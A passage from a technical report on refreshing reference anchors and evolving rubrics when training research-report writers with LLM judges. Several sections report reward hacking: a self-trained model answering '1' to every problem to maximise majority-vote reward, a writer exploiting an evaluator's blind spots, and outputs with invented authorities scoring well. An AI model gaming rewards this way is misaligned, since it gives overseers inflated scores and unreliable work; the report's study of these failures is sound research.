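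But an old anchor can saturate in a way that an old rejected answer doesn't. Under a win/loss reward, a policy that nearly always beats an old report gets almost no signal from it. DPO has no threshold for winning. Updating the reference policy to the latest model at the start of each round returns m to zero, so every pair gets half weight again, however much better the chosen answer is. The success of old rejected answers therefore doesn't support training reports with GRPO against an old anchor alone.

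Combining an old anchor with a newer one is closer to what these experiments support. Suppose a rollout's reward is the average of its verdicts against the old and newer anchors. If all eight rollouts beat the old report, that verdict adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO subtracts it out. If one rollout loses to the old report, its reward drops below what the newer anchor alone would have given it. The old anchor would then mostly penalize rollouts that fall below the old report's quality, whereas an old rejected answer provides contrast on nearly every prompt.

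A developer who trains a report writer with DPO could copy the preference experiments more directly by using the initial model's reports as rejected answers and newer reports as chosen ones. No published study appears to have done this. Even if it worked as well as in chat, the policy would mainly learn from the differences between its old and new reports. Errors that appear in both would probably remain, as they would with an anchor.

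## Can a refreshed anchor lock in the policy's own errors?

A refreshed anchor can lock in errors in two ways. If the policy's report and the anchor contain the same error, the judge sees no difference between them on that point. And when the same judge repeatedly selects outputs, whatever it overrates builds up. A fixed anchor protects against either problem less than one might expect. Nobody appears to have measured these effects in training on research reports, so the evidence comes mostly from mathematics problems, chat, multiple-choice tests and medical questions.

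### How a shared error drops out of the comparison

Suppose the third-largest insurer earned $92 billion in premiums, but the policy model usually writes $74 billion because it relies on an outdated page. In a group of eight rollouts, six give the wrong figure and two give the right one. The reports are otherwise equally good, and the judge would give each 8.0. The judge can't open the insurer's accounts, so it treats the anchor as correct and deducts half a point from any report that contradicts it.

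The first anchor comes from an outside model and has the right figure. The developer then replaces it with a typical report from the policy, which has the wrong figure. The table shows the marks before and after the refresh, and the GRPO advantages that result if the marks are used as rewards.

| Rollouts | Premium figure | Mark, outside anchor | Advantage | Mark, refreshed anchor | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
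| Six | $74 billion (wrong) | 7.5 | −0.58 | 8.0 | +0.58 |
| Two | $92 billion (right) | 8.0 | +1.73 | 7.5 | −1.73 |

After the refresh, the policy loses half a mark for giving the right figure and nothing for giving the wrong one, so it learns to avoid the right figure.

The result depends on the judge. A judge that ignored disagreements it couldn't settle would penalize neither figure under either anchor, and one that checked the accounts would penalize the wrong figure under both. An outside anchor can correct an error only while some rollouts avoid it. If all eight contain the error, they all lose the same half-mark, and GRPO cancels the penalty when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

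Judges sometimes penalize correct answers because the reference is incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 short answers that reference-based labels marked as wrong but human annotators considered factually correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. In a larger set of 624 answers, reference-based judging wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete.

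*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found a different failure, in which judges given an incorrect reference answer often ignored it and relied on what they had learned in training. Common changes to the prompt didn't stop this. The two findings are compatible if judges use the reference only when training has left them without a firm answer. In that case, a wrong anchor would mislead a judge about an obscure premium figure, but a common misconception might persist even when the anchor is correct.

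### Outside models share many of the same errors

An anchor from another model helps against an error only if that model doesn't make the same error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

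More accurate models shared more errors. According to the regression for the first set, two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. Having the same developer adds only about two percentage points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity. A stronger anchor writer may therefore make fewer errors than a weaker one but share a larger fraction of them with the policy.

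Using several models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

These rates may be too high for research reports. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, often designed to be tempting, whereas a premium figure can be wrong in many more ways. However, research agents often find the same web pages, and two models that rely on the same outdated page will repeat its figure.

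Shared errors also affect the judge. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models and found that this overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because their wrong answers were marked correct whenever the marking model had made the same mistake. If the judge has the wrong premium figure too, even a correct outside anchor may not help.

### How repeated selection builds up bias

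The second problem doesn't require a shared factual error. Write the judge's mark for a report as

J = Q + B

where Q is the report's true quality and B is the judge's bias. B includes anything that the judge overrates every time it reads the text, such as polish or length. Suppose that Q and B are independent and normally distributed across the rollouts for a prompt, with Var(Q) = 1 and Var(B) = 0.25. The marks then have a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.12.

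The best of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the report with the highest mark leads the average by 1.59. Quality and bias contribute to that lead in proportion to their variances:

gain in Q = 1.59 × 1 / 1.25 = 1.27

gain in B = 1.59 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.32

If that report becomes the anchor and the policy learns to write similar ones, both gains carry over to the next round. The table continues the calculation for five rounds, assuming that Var(Q) halves each round as the rollouts become more alike in quality, while Var(B) stays at 0.25.

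| Round | Var(Q) | Gain in quality | Gain in bias | Bias as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.27 | 0.32 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 80% |
| Total | | 3.05 | 2.45 | 45% |

The judge's marks rise by 5.50, but true quality rises by only 3.05.

Bias makes up a growing share of each gain because the calculation assumes that Var(Q) falls and Var(B) doesn't. If the two fell in proportion, bias would stay at 20% of each gain. The calculation also assumes that the policy fully learns to match the selected report. If it moved only halfway, both gains would halve and the shares would stay the same. Random judging errors make selection less accurate but, unlike bias, don't build up in the text.

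Assuming that Q and B are independent is probably the most optimistic choice, since quality then never falls. In a report of limited length, polish may take space from evidence, which would make Q and B negatively correlated. With the variances in round five, a correlation of −0.5 would eliminate the gain in quality, and a stronger negative correlation would make the selected report worse than average.

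### A fixed anchor doesn't remove the bias

When the anchor is fixed, the same judge compares rollouts with it, so polish gives a rollout the same advantage. Under a win/loss reward, this bias eventually stops growing, but only because the reward saturates and all learning stops.

Suppose the developer had kept an average report from the initial policy as the anchor. After the first two rounds' gains, the policy's rollouts would score 2.83 marks above the anchor on average, with a standard deviation of 0.71. They would win more than 99.9% of comparisons, and nearly every group would saturate. Training would stop with 2.10 marks of added quality and 0.73 of added bias. Refreshing the anchor for three more rounds would add another 0.95 of quality and 1.72 of bias.

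Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful the bias is. A little too much polish may be acceptable, but confident claims without evidence are not. The choice hardly arises under a ratio reward such as RACE, because the policy can keep pursuing both quality and bias without a refresh.

### Do judges favour their own model's answers?

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model, is one possible source of B. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then each ranked all the answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did, and all eight showed this effect. The effect persisted when the judges had no rubric, and it weakened by only about 0.09 positions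 when they were told which model wrote each answer.

The strength of judges' preference for their own work varies. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own work an extra 0.83 points, after adjustment for its strictness and other judges' ratings of the work. That is about twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard. Grok 4.5 gave its own work only an extra 0.11 points.

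Much of what looks like self-preference may be uncertainty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) measured how often judges voted for their own answer when it was worse than a competitor's, then replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. Judges often voted for the replacement too, and this accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. About half of the earlier findings retested in the paper lost statistical significance.

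The remainder was larger for bigger judges in one model family, Qwen2.5. The table shows that family's results on AlpacaEval, where a panel of three other models decided which answer was worse.

| Judge | Chance of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
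| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

Larger judges made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes depended on who wrote the answer. For the largest, more than half of the original effect remained.

Ansari and colleagues held each answer fixed, so differences in answer quality can't explain their result. But they had no independent record of which answers were medically correct. A model that is wrong about a drug may repeat the error when judging and rank its own answer highly without favouring its own style, which would still be a problem for training. *Verification Mirage* (2026) offers some evidence for this explanation, since on medical image questions models favoured their own answers more strongly, on average, when those answers were wrong.

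If the judge uniformly prefers the policy's text and every report in a group comes from the policy, all the marks rise equally and GRPO removes the increase. When the judge compares the policy's reports with an outside anchor, the same preference inflates the policy's win rate, which could lead a developer to retire a good anchor too early. Once the policy's own report replaces that anchor, the win rate falls back towards 50% and no longer shows the inflation.

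### When the anchors go in circles

Refreshing assumes that a report which beats the current anchor is also better than earlier anchors. This assumption is called transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. Suppose a judge compares two reports on three criteria and picks the one that wins on more of them.

| Report | Figures | Coverage | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
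| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Report A beats report B on figures and coverage, B beats C on figures and readability, and C beats A on coverage and readability. If C is the first anchor, the policy can replace it with B, then A, then another report like C. The developer records three successful refreshes, but the anchor is no better than at the start. This cycle could not happen if the judge gave each report a single score that didn't depend on the report it was compared with.

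Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens with chat answers. They had two judges compare answers to AlpacaEval's instructions within four sets of three models, showing each pair in both orders. Preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and on 21% to 23% with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. The second range is close to the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair.

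GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate came from the three most similar models, which is a concern for refreshing because successive anchors from one policy are usually similar. However, Xu and colleagues found no complete cycles among 20 models when they averaged over all the instructions. A policy is therefore unlikely to cycle overall, though its anchors may do so on some prompts. Both judges are several generations old, and current ones may be more consistent.

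Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitivity by 17% to 44% compared with using a random order. A checklist reduced it slightly, while step-by-step reasoning increased it. Allowing ties also increased it, which matters for win/tie/loss rewards.

*Back to Blackwell* (2026) changes the objective instead. Since a cycle has no best member, the paper looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its most difficult opponent. In the example, a policy that wrote reports like A, B and C a third of the time each would win as often as it lost against each of them. A newest-anchor rule gives the policy no incentive to settle on this mix, because the policy only has to beat one report at a time.

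### What happens when a model trains on its own labels

The clearest evidence that refreshing can cause lasting damage comes from training on math problems. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without answer keys. For each problem, the model wrote 32 solutions, and the most common final answer became the label. Solutions with that answer received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. The labels therefore changed as the policy changed.

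At its best, this roughly doubled the model's accuracy on test problems. On DAPO, a set of about 17,400 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed as the reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered different problems with incoherent text followed by the same final answer, 1. Giving the same answer to every problem earns the maximum reward because all 32 solutions then agree.

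The method can reinforce an error well before that point. If a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 60%, the wrong answer will have the majority in about 84% of groups of 32 answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that optimizing this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

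Shafayat and colleagues also trained the policy on fixed labels, which were majority answers generated once by the initial model. Training was much more stable than with refreshed labels, and performance was comparable. This is the closest available comparison between a fixed and a moving standard that both come from the policy's own model. Keeping the labels fixed prevented the collapse, even though many of them must have been wrong.

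Another of their experiments supports the point about saturation. On the easiest third of the problems, the reward quickly rose to about 0.9 and stayed there, and accuracy didn't collapse during three passes through the data. The researchers think the model had too little signal left to learn to exploit the reward.

The collapse occurs in more than one model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested majority-vote labels and rewards based on the model's own confidence. Only one model, specialized in mathematics, avoided failure in long training runs, and only with majority voting. Researchers have since developed safeguards, such as detecting when correct answers are disappearing from the vote. But the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

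An anchor is less dangerous than a majority label in one respect. A rollout has to be better than its anchor, rather than just agree with the majority, and a competent judge would not prefer incoherent text. Using refreshed anchors to train a model to write reports would more likely fail gradually, through unsupported claims or repeated errors that still read well. These would be harder to notice than a model answering 1 to every question.

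### Replacing old data or adding to it

Researchers studying model collapse, the decline of models trained repeatedly on their own outputs, have examined whether keeping the original data helps. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models on short stories. They either replaced the existing data with new stories generated by each model or added the new stories to it, then trained the next model from scratch on the result. The table shows the prediction error of a 9-million-parameter model on held-out stories, where lower is better.

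| Training data | First model | Fourth model | Tenth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model's stories only | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Newest model's stories only, in growing amounts | 1.82 | 2.18 | – |
| Original stories plus all later ones | 1.82 | 1.74 | – |

Replacing each dataset with the next made the models worse, and generating more data only slowed the decline. Accumulating the data prevented it. In a simpler mathematical model, the error after ten iterations is 10 times the initial error if each dataset replaces the last, but only 1.55 times if the data accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.65 times its initial value, however many iterations are run.

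GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not people, wrote the original stories, so the stories were useful because they came from outside the loop. They remained useful as their share of the data shrank. *Position* (2025), a paper on what model collapse means, points out that when data accumulate, the original data's share falls towards zero but the error stays bounded.

These results apply directly to a policy that imitates refreshed reports, but less directly to anchors, which the policy doesn't copy. Another difference is that the models trained on everything their predecessors wrote, whereas anchor training selects the better outputs. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of selection in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. A verifier accepts or rejects each generated example, and the next model trains only on the accepted ones.

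In linear regression, the model provably converges to the verifier's estimate. If that estimate is right, the model keeps improving. If it is slightly wrong, the model improves at first, because selection removes random error, and then levels off or gets worse. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same estimate.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, the first image generator was trained on 500 real images, and each later generator was trained on the generated images that a verifier rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, the latest generator scored 21.17 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, quality plateaued early or declined.

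Yi and colleagues' result is more favorable than the quality-plus-bias calculation in one way, because the model's error can't grow beyond the verifier's. Their verifier rejects anything too far from its own estimate, so it would reject too much polish as well as too little. A judge that always prefers the more polished report sets no such limit, and each refresh slightly raises the amount of polish needed to beat the anchor.

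### Is judging a report easier than writing one?

A common reply is that models can improve on their own outputs wherever judging is easier than generating. Shafayat and colleagues define this generation-verification gap as positive when the answer a verifier picks from several attempts is right more often than a single attempt. Many mathematics problems have a positive gap because their solutions can be hard to find but easy to check.

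A positive gap shows that selection helps on average, but it doesn't limit how much bias builds up. In the fifth round of the earlier calculation, the selected report is still better than average by 0.16, even though 80% of the gain in marks is bias.

A gap probably exists for reports overall, since the judge that Du and colleagues tested usually agreed with experts on which of two reports was better. It is probably largest for readability and structure, which a judge can assess from the text alone. Checking a citation is also easier than finding the source, because the judge only has to open one page and compare it with the claim. But a judge that never opens the page doesn't have this advantage, and may prefer a wrong premium figure stated confidently to a correct one stated cautiously.

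Omissions, however, are hard for the judge to detect. If every report leaves out a major lawsuit against one of the insurers, nothing in the text shows that the lawsuit is missing, and every citation can still be correct. To find the omission, the judge would have to search for lawsuits itself, which is about as much work as researching that part of the report.

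## Can the standard be raised without replacing the reference report?

A developer can also raise the standard by changing the judge's criteria, either alongside the old reference report or in place of it. Suppose all eight reports on the insurers beat the anchor, but only three state which year each premium figure refers to. Under a new criterion that requires the year, those three score 1 and the other five score 0. If nothing else separates the reports, GRPO gives the three an advantage of +1.29 and the others −0.77, so the prompt provides a training signal again without a new anchor.

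Fixed criteria can saturate too. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared responses from an untrained model with those from a model after 120 steps of training on fixed criteria. The share of prompts on which every response got the same checklist score rose from 19% to 53%. With a judge that graded on a continuous scale, the share fell from 50% to 34%, so saturation depends on the scoring method as well as the criteria.

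A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. Two recent methods train models on research reports with rubrics that change during training. Two others test the idea on medical questions, creative writing and roleplay.

### Criteria written from the current reports

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained a research agent with criteria that can change at every step. For each prompt, the method works as follows:

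1. Before training, a search retrieves documents about the question, and a language model writes initial criteria from them. These criteria stay in force throughout training.
2. During training, the policy researches the question and writes eight reports.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, their search results and the existing criteria, and proposes up to five new ones. Positive criteria describe strengths that only some reports have, and negative criteria describe faults.
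4. GPT-4.1-mini scores each report on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1.
5. The system discards any added criterion on which all eight reports got the same score. Of the rest, it keeps the five with the largest standard deviation.

A report's reward is

score = sum of (weight × criterion score) / sum of the positive weights

Negative criteria have negative weights. A report that fully meets two positive criteria of weight 1 but has a fault of weight −1 scores (1 + 1 − 1) / 2 = 0.5.

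The criteria can contain information that most of the reports lack. If one of the eight reports mentions a lawsuit against an insurer, GPT-4.1 can write a criterion requiring it, and the other seven lose marks for leaving it out. Comparing the reports with an anchor from last week's policy can't penalize that omission unless the anchor also mentions the lawsuit.

Shao and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on research sessions by GPT-5, then trained it with this method for 4,000 steps. Reinforcement learning raised its score on DeepResearch Bench from 39.0 to 45.4, which means its reports went from earning about 64% of the references' marks to about 83%. Its average on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research.

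Most of that gain probably doesn't depend on changing the criteria. The average over three benchmarks rose by about 12 points over the full run. In a separate comparison over 2,500 steps, training with evolving criteria scored at most two points higher on that average than training with only the initial criteria. This lead grew during training, as expected if fixed criteria become less useful as the policy improves. But the evidence is modest, because the lead is small and seems to come from one run of each version.

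The source of the initial criteria mattered about as much. The table shows results after 500 steps with fixed criteria. SQAv2 tests answers about scientific literature, and these runs trained only on scientific questions.

| Fixed criteria | SQAv2 | DeepResearch Bench | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 73.4 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric for all prompts | 80.6 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
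| Written from a model's memory | 83.2 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Written from search results | 82.8 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

Criteria based on search results were more specific. About 56% of them stated a fact the answer should contain, compared with 22% of those written from memory. However, none of the fixed rubrics raised the score on DeepResearch Bench in 500 steps, and the higher averages came almost entirely from SQAv2.

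The method also works with a weaker judge, at least on average. When Qwen3-8B, the model that training started from, both wrote and applied the criteria, the four-benchmark average rose by 4.4 points in 1,000 steps, versus 5.7 with the GPT models. On DeepResearch Bench, the gain was only 0.1 points with Qwen3-8B and 1.1 with the GPT models.

### A fault nobody anticipated

Shao and colleagues illustrate the method with a single prompt that asks for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before answering. They trained Qwen3-8B on it repeatedly, without search tools. The only initial criterion was that the survey mention the paper that first proposed the technique.

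Some of the resulting surveys contained Python code. When the criteria were allowed to evolve, GPT-4.1 added one against irrelevant code, and surveys with code became less common than in a run that kept only the initial criterion. The method's main attraction is that it can catch problems like this, which a developer would be unlikely to anticipate. But the fixed rubric was deliberately narrow, and code in a survey is easy to spot. If all eight reports took a premium figure from the same outdated page, the error would be much harder to notice.

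The main training run offers some evidence that changing criteria don't replace an external check. A separate reward measured whether the cited text supported each claim. Shao and colleagues switched this reward off after 650 steps because it had levelled off and was slowing training. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation quality had fallen, even though the criteria had kept evolving throughout. In a comparison, performance was similar with and without the citation reward, so the check may matter mainly in long runs.

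### One model that writes and evaluates reports

In DR Tulu, other models write the criteria and apply them. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give both jobs to the policy. Their method, SCORE, trains one set of weights to write reports and evaluate them. They argue that the two roles need similar abilities, and show that models that write better reports also tend to evaluate reports better. That correlation is across different models, so it doesn't prove that training in one role improves the other.

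At each step, the evaluator picks criteria from a pool and gives them weights. The writer sees these criteria, searches for evidence and writes eight reports on each question. The evaluator then does its own searches to check claims and look for gaps, and scores the reports. The writer's reward for a report is

reward = validity × (1 + sum of (weight × criterion score))

A report with a validity score of zero gets no reward, however well it does on the other criteria. The system also sets a report's reward to zero if the evaluator does too few searches. GRPO updates the model as a writer, and a separate update changes which criteria it prefers as an evaluator.

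Zhu and colleagues tested two small models in two existing research agents: open-deep-research, which searches step by step, and gpt-researcher, which plans first. Each cell below gives the overall score on DeepResearch Bench, then the percentage of valid citations.

| Model and agent | Before training | GRPO | DPO | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, step by step | 27.00 / 22.6 | 23.41 / 28.6 | 26.13 / 28.0 | 30.07 / 30.6 |
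| Qwen 7B, step by step | 31.92 / 11.8 | 32.67 / 16.1 | 33.91 / 13.8 | 34.43 / 19.4 |
| Llama 8B, plan first | 28.92 / 38.2 | 16.97 / 0.0 | 33.58 / 34.5 | 33.89 / 52.4 |
| Qwen 7B, plan first | 32.00 / 36.1 | 30.03 / 51.6 | 35.85 / 30.8 | 35.91 / 66.2 |

SCORE has the best overall score in every row, but in three of the four it leads DPO by about half a point or less. Its lead in citations is much larger, especially in the agent that plans first. Readability fell by 0.7 to 2.9 points in all four cases, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to denser analysis and citations.

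On DeepResearchEval, a second benchmark with criteria tailored to each question, SCORE came first or tied for first on every measure. For the Qwen model in the step-by-step agent, SCORE raised coverage from 4.4 to 6.3 out of ten, while DPO raised it to 4.6. For Llama in the same agent, SCORE and DPO scored almost the same.

These results don't show that a changing evaluator fixes anchors that have become too easy. The best score, 35.91, means that model's reports earned only about 56% of the marks the references did, so none of these models was close to matching the references. GPT-5.2 both set the evaluator's rules during training and judged the final reports, so the policy may have learned some of that judge's preferences.

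The ablations suggest that SCORE is useful but fragile. Removing any one component made the reports less comprehensive. When Zhu and colleagues stopped updating the writer but kept training the evaluator, citation validity fell sharply. They think the evaluator learned to choose superficial criteria that made the reports more alike and discouraged citations, which vary from report to report.

The number of reports per question also mattered. With three, the reward barely improved, and with ten, the model collapsed and its outputs suddenly lost variety. Larger training sets also led to early collapse, with rewards rising and then falling. According to Zhu and colleagues, the writer had found the evaluator's blind spots and the reports became less accurate. Their main runs lasted only 50 to 120 steps, on 255 questions for Qwen and 2,380 for Llama, and they recommend strict early stopping.

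### Agreement between reports is not accuracy

The evaluator's reward in SCORE is the average similarity between the conclusions of reports on the same question. If reports agree more than they have recently, the model becomes more likely to choose the same criteria again. This makes some sense, since vague criteria may well produce inconsistent reports. But reports can agree on a false conclusion, just as the majority-vote labels in mathematics can be wrong.

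Suppose each of eight reports gives either the right premium figure or the same wrong one. The table shows how many of the 28 possible pairs would match.

| Reports with the right figure | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 6 | 57% |
| 8 | 100% |

If two reports are right at first and a criterion causes two more to include a check of the insurer's accounts, accuracy doubles but agreement falls from 57% to 43%.

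SCORE uses a cruder measure, TF-IDF similarity, which compares the words in the conclusions and gives more weight to rare ones. Two conclusions that differ only in saying $92 billion or $74 billion would still count as similar. Zhu and colleagues describe agreement as a sign of stability, not correctness, and their proof shows only that the reward estimates how reproducible the reports are. The writer gets no direct reward for agreement, which limits the harm, but agreement influences the criteria the writer has to meet, and both roles share the same weights.

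Three parts of SCORE remain outside this loop:

- Retrieved evidence can contradict a false claim, though the model chooses the searches and interprets the results. During training, the searches cover a fixed local collection of Wikidata.
- GPT-5.2 acts as a controller that training doesn't change. Every five steps it reads training statistics and adjusts the rules for the evaluator, such as which criterion is compulsory and how many searches to make. It doesn't check the reports' facts.
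- The reference policy for the KL penalty is fixed too, but it provides no evidence about the world and has the initial model's errors.

Only the retrieved evidence can show that a premium figure is wrong, and only if the model looks for it.

### Evidence from medicine, writing and roleplay

Experiments on other kinds of text help separate the benefit of changing the criteria from the quality of whatever writes them. In *EvoRubric*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write both responses and the criteria for scoring them. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses and then four sets of criteria. A frozen copy of the initial policy rejects invalid criteria, and a separate frozen model scores the responses against the remaining criteria. The policy gets a higher reward for criteria that pass the validity check, distinguish between the responses, and rank them similarly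 to the other sets.

The table gives averages over two medical benchmarks, two writing benchmarks and one science question benchmark. None of these experiments included DR Tulu's search and citation training.

| Criteria during training | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 48.30 | 54.53 |
| Fixed | 52.90 | 59.05 |
| Changing, from an untrained model of the same size | 53.19 | 59.07 |
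| Changing, from the policy as it learns to write them | 56.28 | 61.13 |

Changing the criteria barely helped when an untrained small model wrote them. Criteria from the stronger GPT-4.1 raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, by 2.72 points over the small model's criteria. EvoRubric raised the score by another 2.88 points.

Human annotators saw less difference between the two models. In a blind comparison on 50 medical prompts, they preferred EvoRubric's answer 48% of the time and the answer from the model trained with GPT-4.1's criteria 38% of the time, a gap that could easily be chance. EvoRubric was well ahead on conciseness, about level on factual correctness and somewhat behind on completeness.

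The validity check greatly slowed the buildup of invalid criteria. Three annotators reviewed the stored criteria for 20 medical prompts after each pass through the training data. With the check, the share of invalid criteria rose from 1.1% after the first pass to 5.1% after the fourth. Without it, the share rose from 12.1% to 39.1%, and the policy ended up scoring lower on one medical benchmark than the untrained model. The checker agreed with the annotators only 78.5% of the time, so a fixed check can help considerably even when it is imperfect.

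Li and colleagues argue that other parts of the reward should change along with the criteria. Every five steps in EvoRS, GPT-5.4 examines recent outputs and proposes changes to the criteria, the scoring method or the way scores combine. The system tries each proposal on the same outputs and keeps the current reward if none is better.

They tested this on creative writing and roleplay, alongside DR Tulu's method of adding criteria from current responses. The last two columns show the share of outputs with signs of reward hacking.

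| Training | Writing score | Roleplay score | Hacking, writing | Hacking, roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.89 | 60.91 | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Fixed general criteria | 56.28 | 59.91 | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| DR Tulu's method | 56.17 | 59.62 | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| EvoRS | 57.00 | 65.68 | 6.5% | 5.3% |

EvoRS's roleplay score fell to 61.16 when it could change only the criteria, and to 60.57 when training used its final reward system from the start. The second result suggests that a standard that suits a trained policy may not suit an untrained one. Similarly, the strongest anchors were harmful early in Lei and colleagues' writing experiments.

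The scoring method may matter even more for research reports. Twenty writing samples with signs of reward hacking, such as invented authorities, averaged 0.96 out of 1 when scored with a checklist, 0.71 with a continuous judge, and 0.42 with a method that deducts marks for faults. A report with made-up premium figures could likewise satisfy a criterion that requires premium figures.

### Moving criteria or moving anchors?

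None of these studies compares changing the criteria with refreshing the anchors. In the chat experiments by Huang and colleagues, a written rubric worked about as well as an anchor from GPT-4o, but both were fixed. The choice for research reports therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how the two methods work.

Criteria can show what makes one report better than another when both beat the anchor. For example, if only one report explains why an insurer's premiums fell, a criterion about that explanation separates them. RACE already scores reports on individual criteria, but it doesn't revise those criteria as the policy improves. Criteria can also miss a strength or weakness that a judge might notice when comparing whole reports.

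Changing criteria still miss much of what the policy misses, because a model writes them by comparing the policy's own reports. If all eight reports omit a lawsuit, the comparison can't reveal it. DR Tulu's filter can also discard a useful criterion that was added earlier. If an added criterion asks for the lawsuit and each report has a 10% chance of mentioning it, all eight will miss it 43% of the time. The system will then discard the criterion because every report got the same score. EvoRubric handles this case better because it only ignores a criterion while every response fails it, and keeps it for later unless newer ones push it out. DR Tulu can also keep the requirement if its first search found the lawsuit, because its initial criteria are permanent.

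An outside anchor that mentions the lawsuit could help in the same way, but an anchor from the policy probably wouldn't mention it either. So where the information comes from matters more than whether the developer stores it as a criterion or a report.

Criteria that change during training need fewer research sessions than new anchors from a stronger model, but more judging. Guan and colleagues spent about $186 per training run on criteria from GPT-4.1, or roughly 1.5 cents each time a prompt came up. Criteria for research reports would cost more because the reports and their search results are longer. The criteria writer can use reports that the policy has already produced, whereas a new anchor from a stronger model takes another research session. Applying the criteria is the larger expense, since scoring eight reports on five initial and five added criteria takes 80 judgments, compared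 with eight for a single anchor. DR Tulu's full run took 70 days and was slowed by limits on calls to outside services.

Individual criteria are easier to audit than anchors. A person can read a one-sentence requirement about insulin storage and decide whether it is correct, as Guan and colleagues' annotators did, while checking an anchor report means going through all its claims and sources. But DR Tulu processes 32 prompts per step and can add five criteria to each, for a total of up to 640,000 criteria over 4,000 steps, so a developer could check only a sample. A missing criterion, like an omission in a report, is also harder to spot than a false one.

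As with changing anchors, rewards from different steps are hard to compare unless the developer keeps the initial criteria for evaluation.

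## How should a refresh be timed, checked and reversed?

Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for refreshing anchors on research reports. The procedure below combines steps that researchers have tried in other kinds of training with steps inferred from the evidence on judges and citations.

| Step | What the developer does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Considers a refresh when rollouts sweep too many groups | Tested for rubrics and practice problems, not anchors |
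| Verify | Checks a new anchor's claims against its sources | Inferred, using existing citation checks |
| Compare | Has an outside judge compare new anchors with old ones | Standard in some game-playing systems, inferred for reports |
| Mix | Keeps some old anchors in training | Tested in a simulated sport |
| Monitor | Tracks the original anchors, an outside judge, sources, length and experts | Outside judges tested on medical and science answers |
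| Restore | Returns to earlier anchors and, if necessary, an earlier policy | Used after failed training runs, with inferred thresholds here |

### When to refresh

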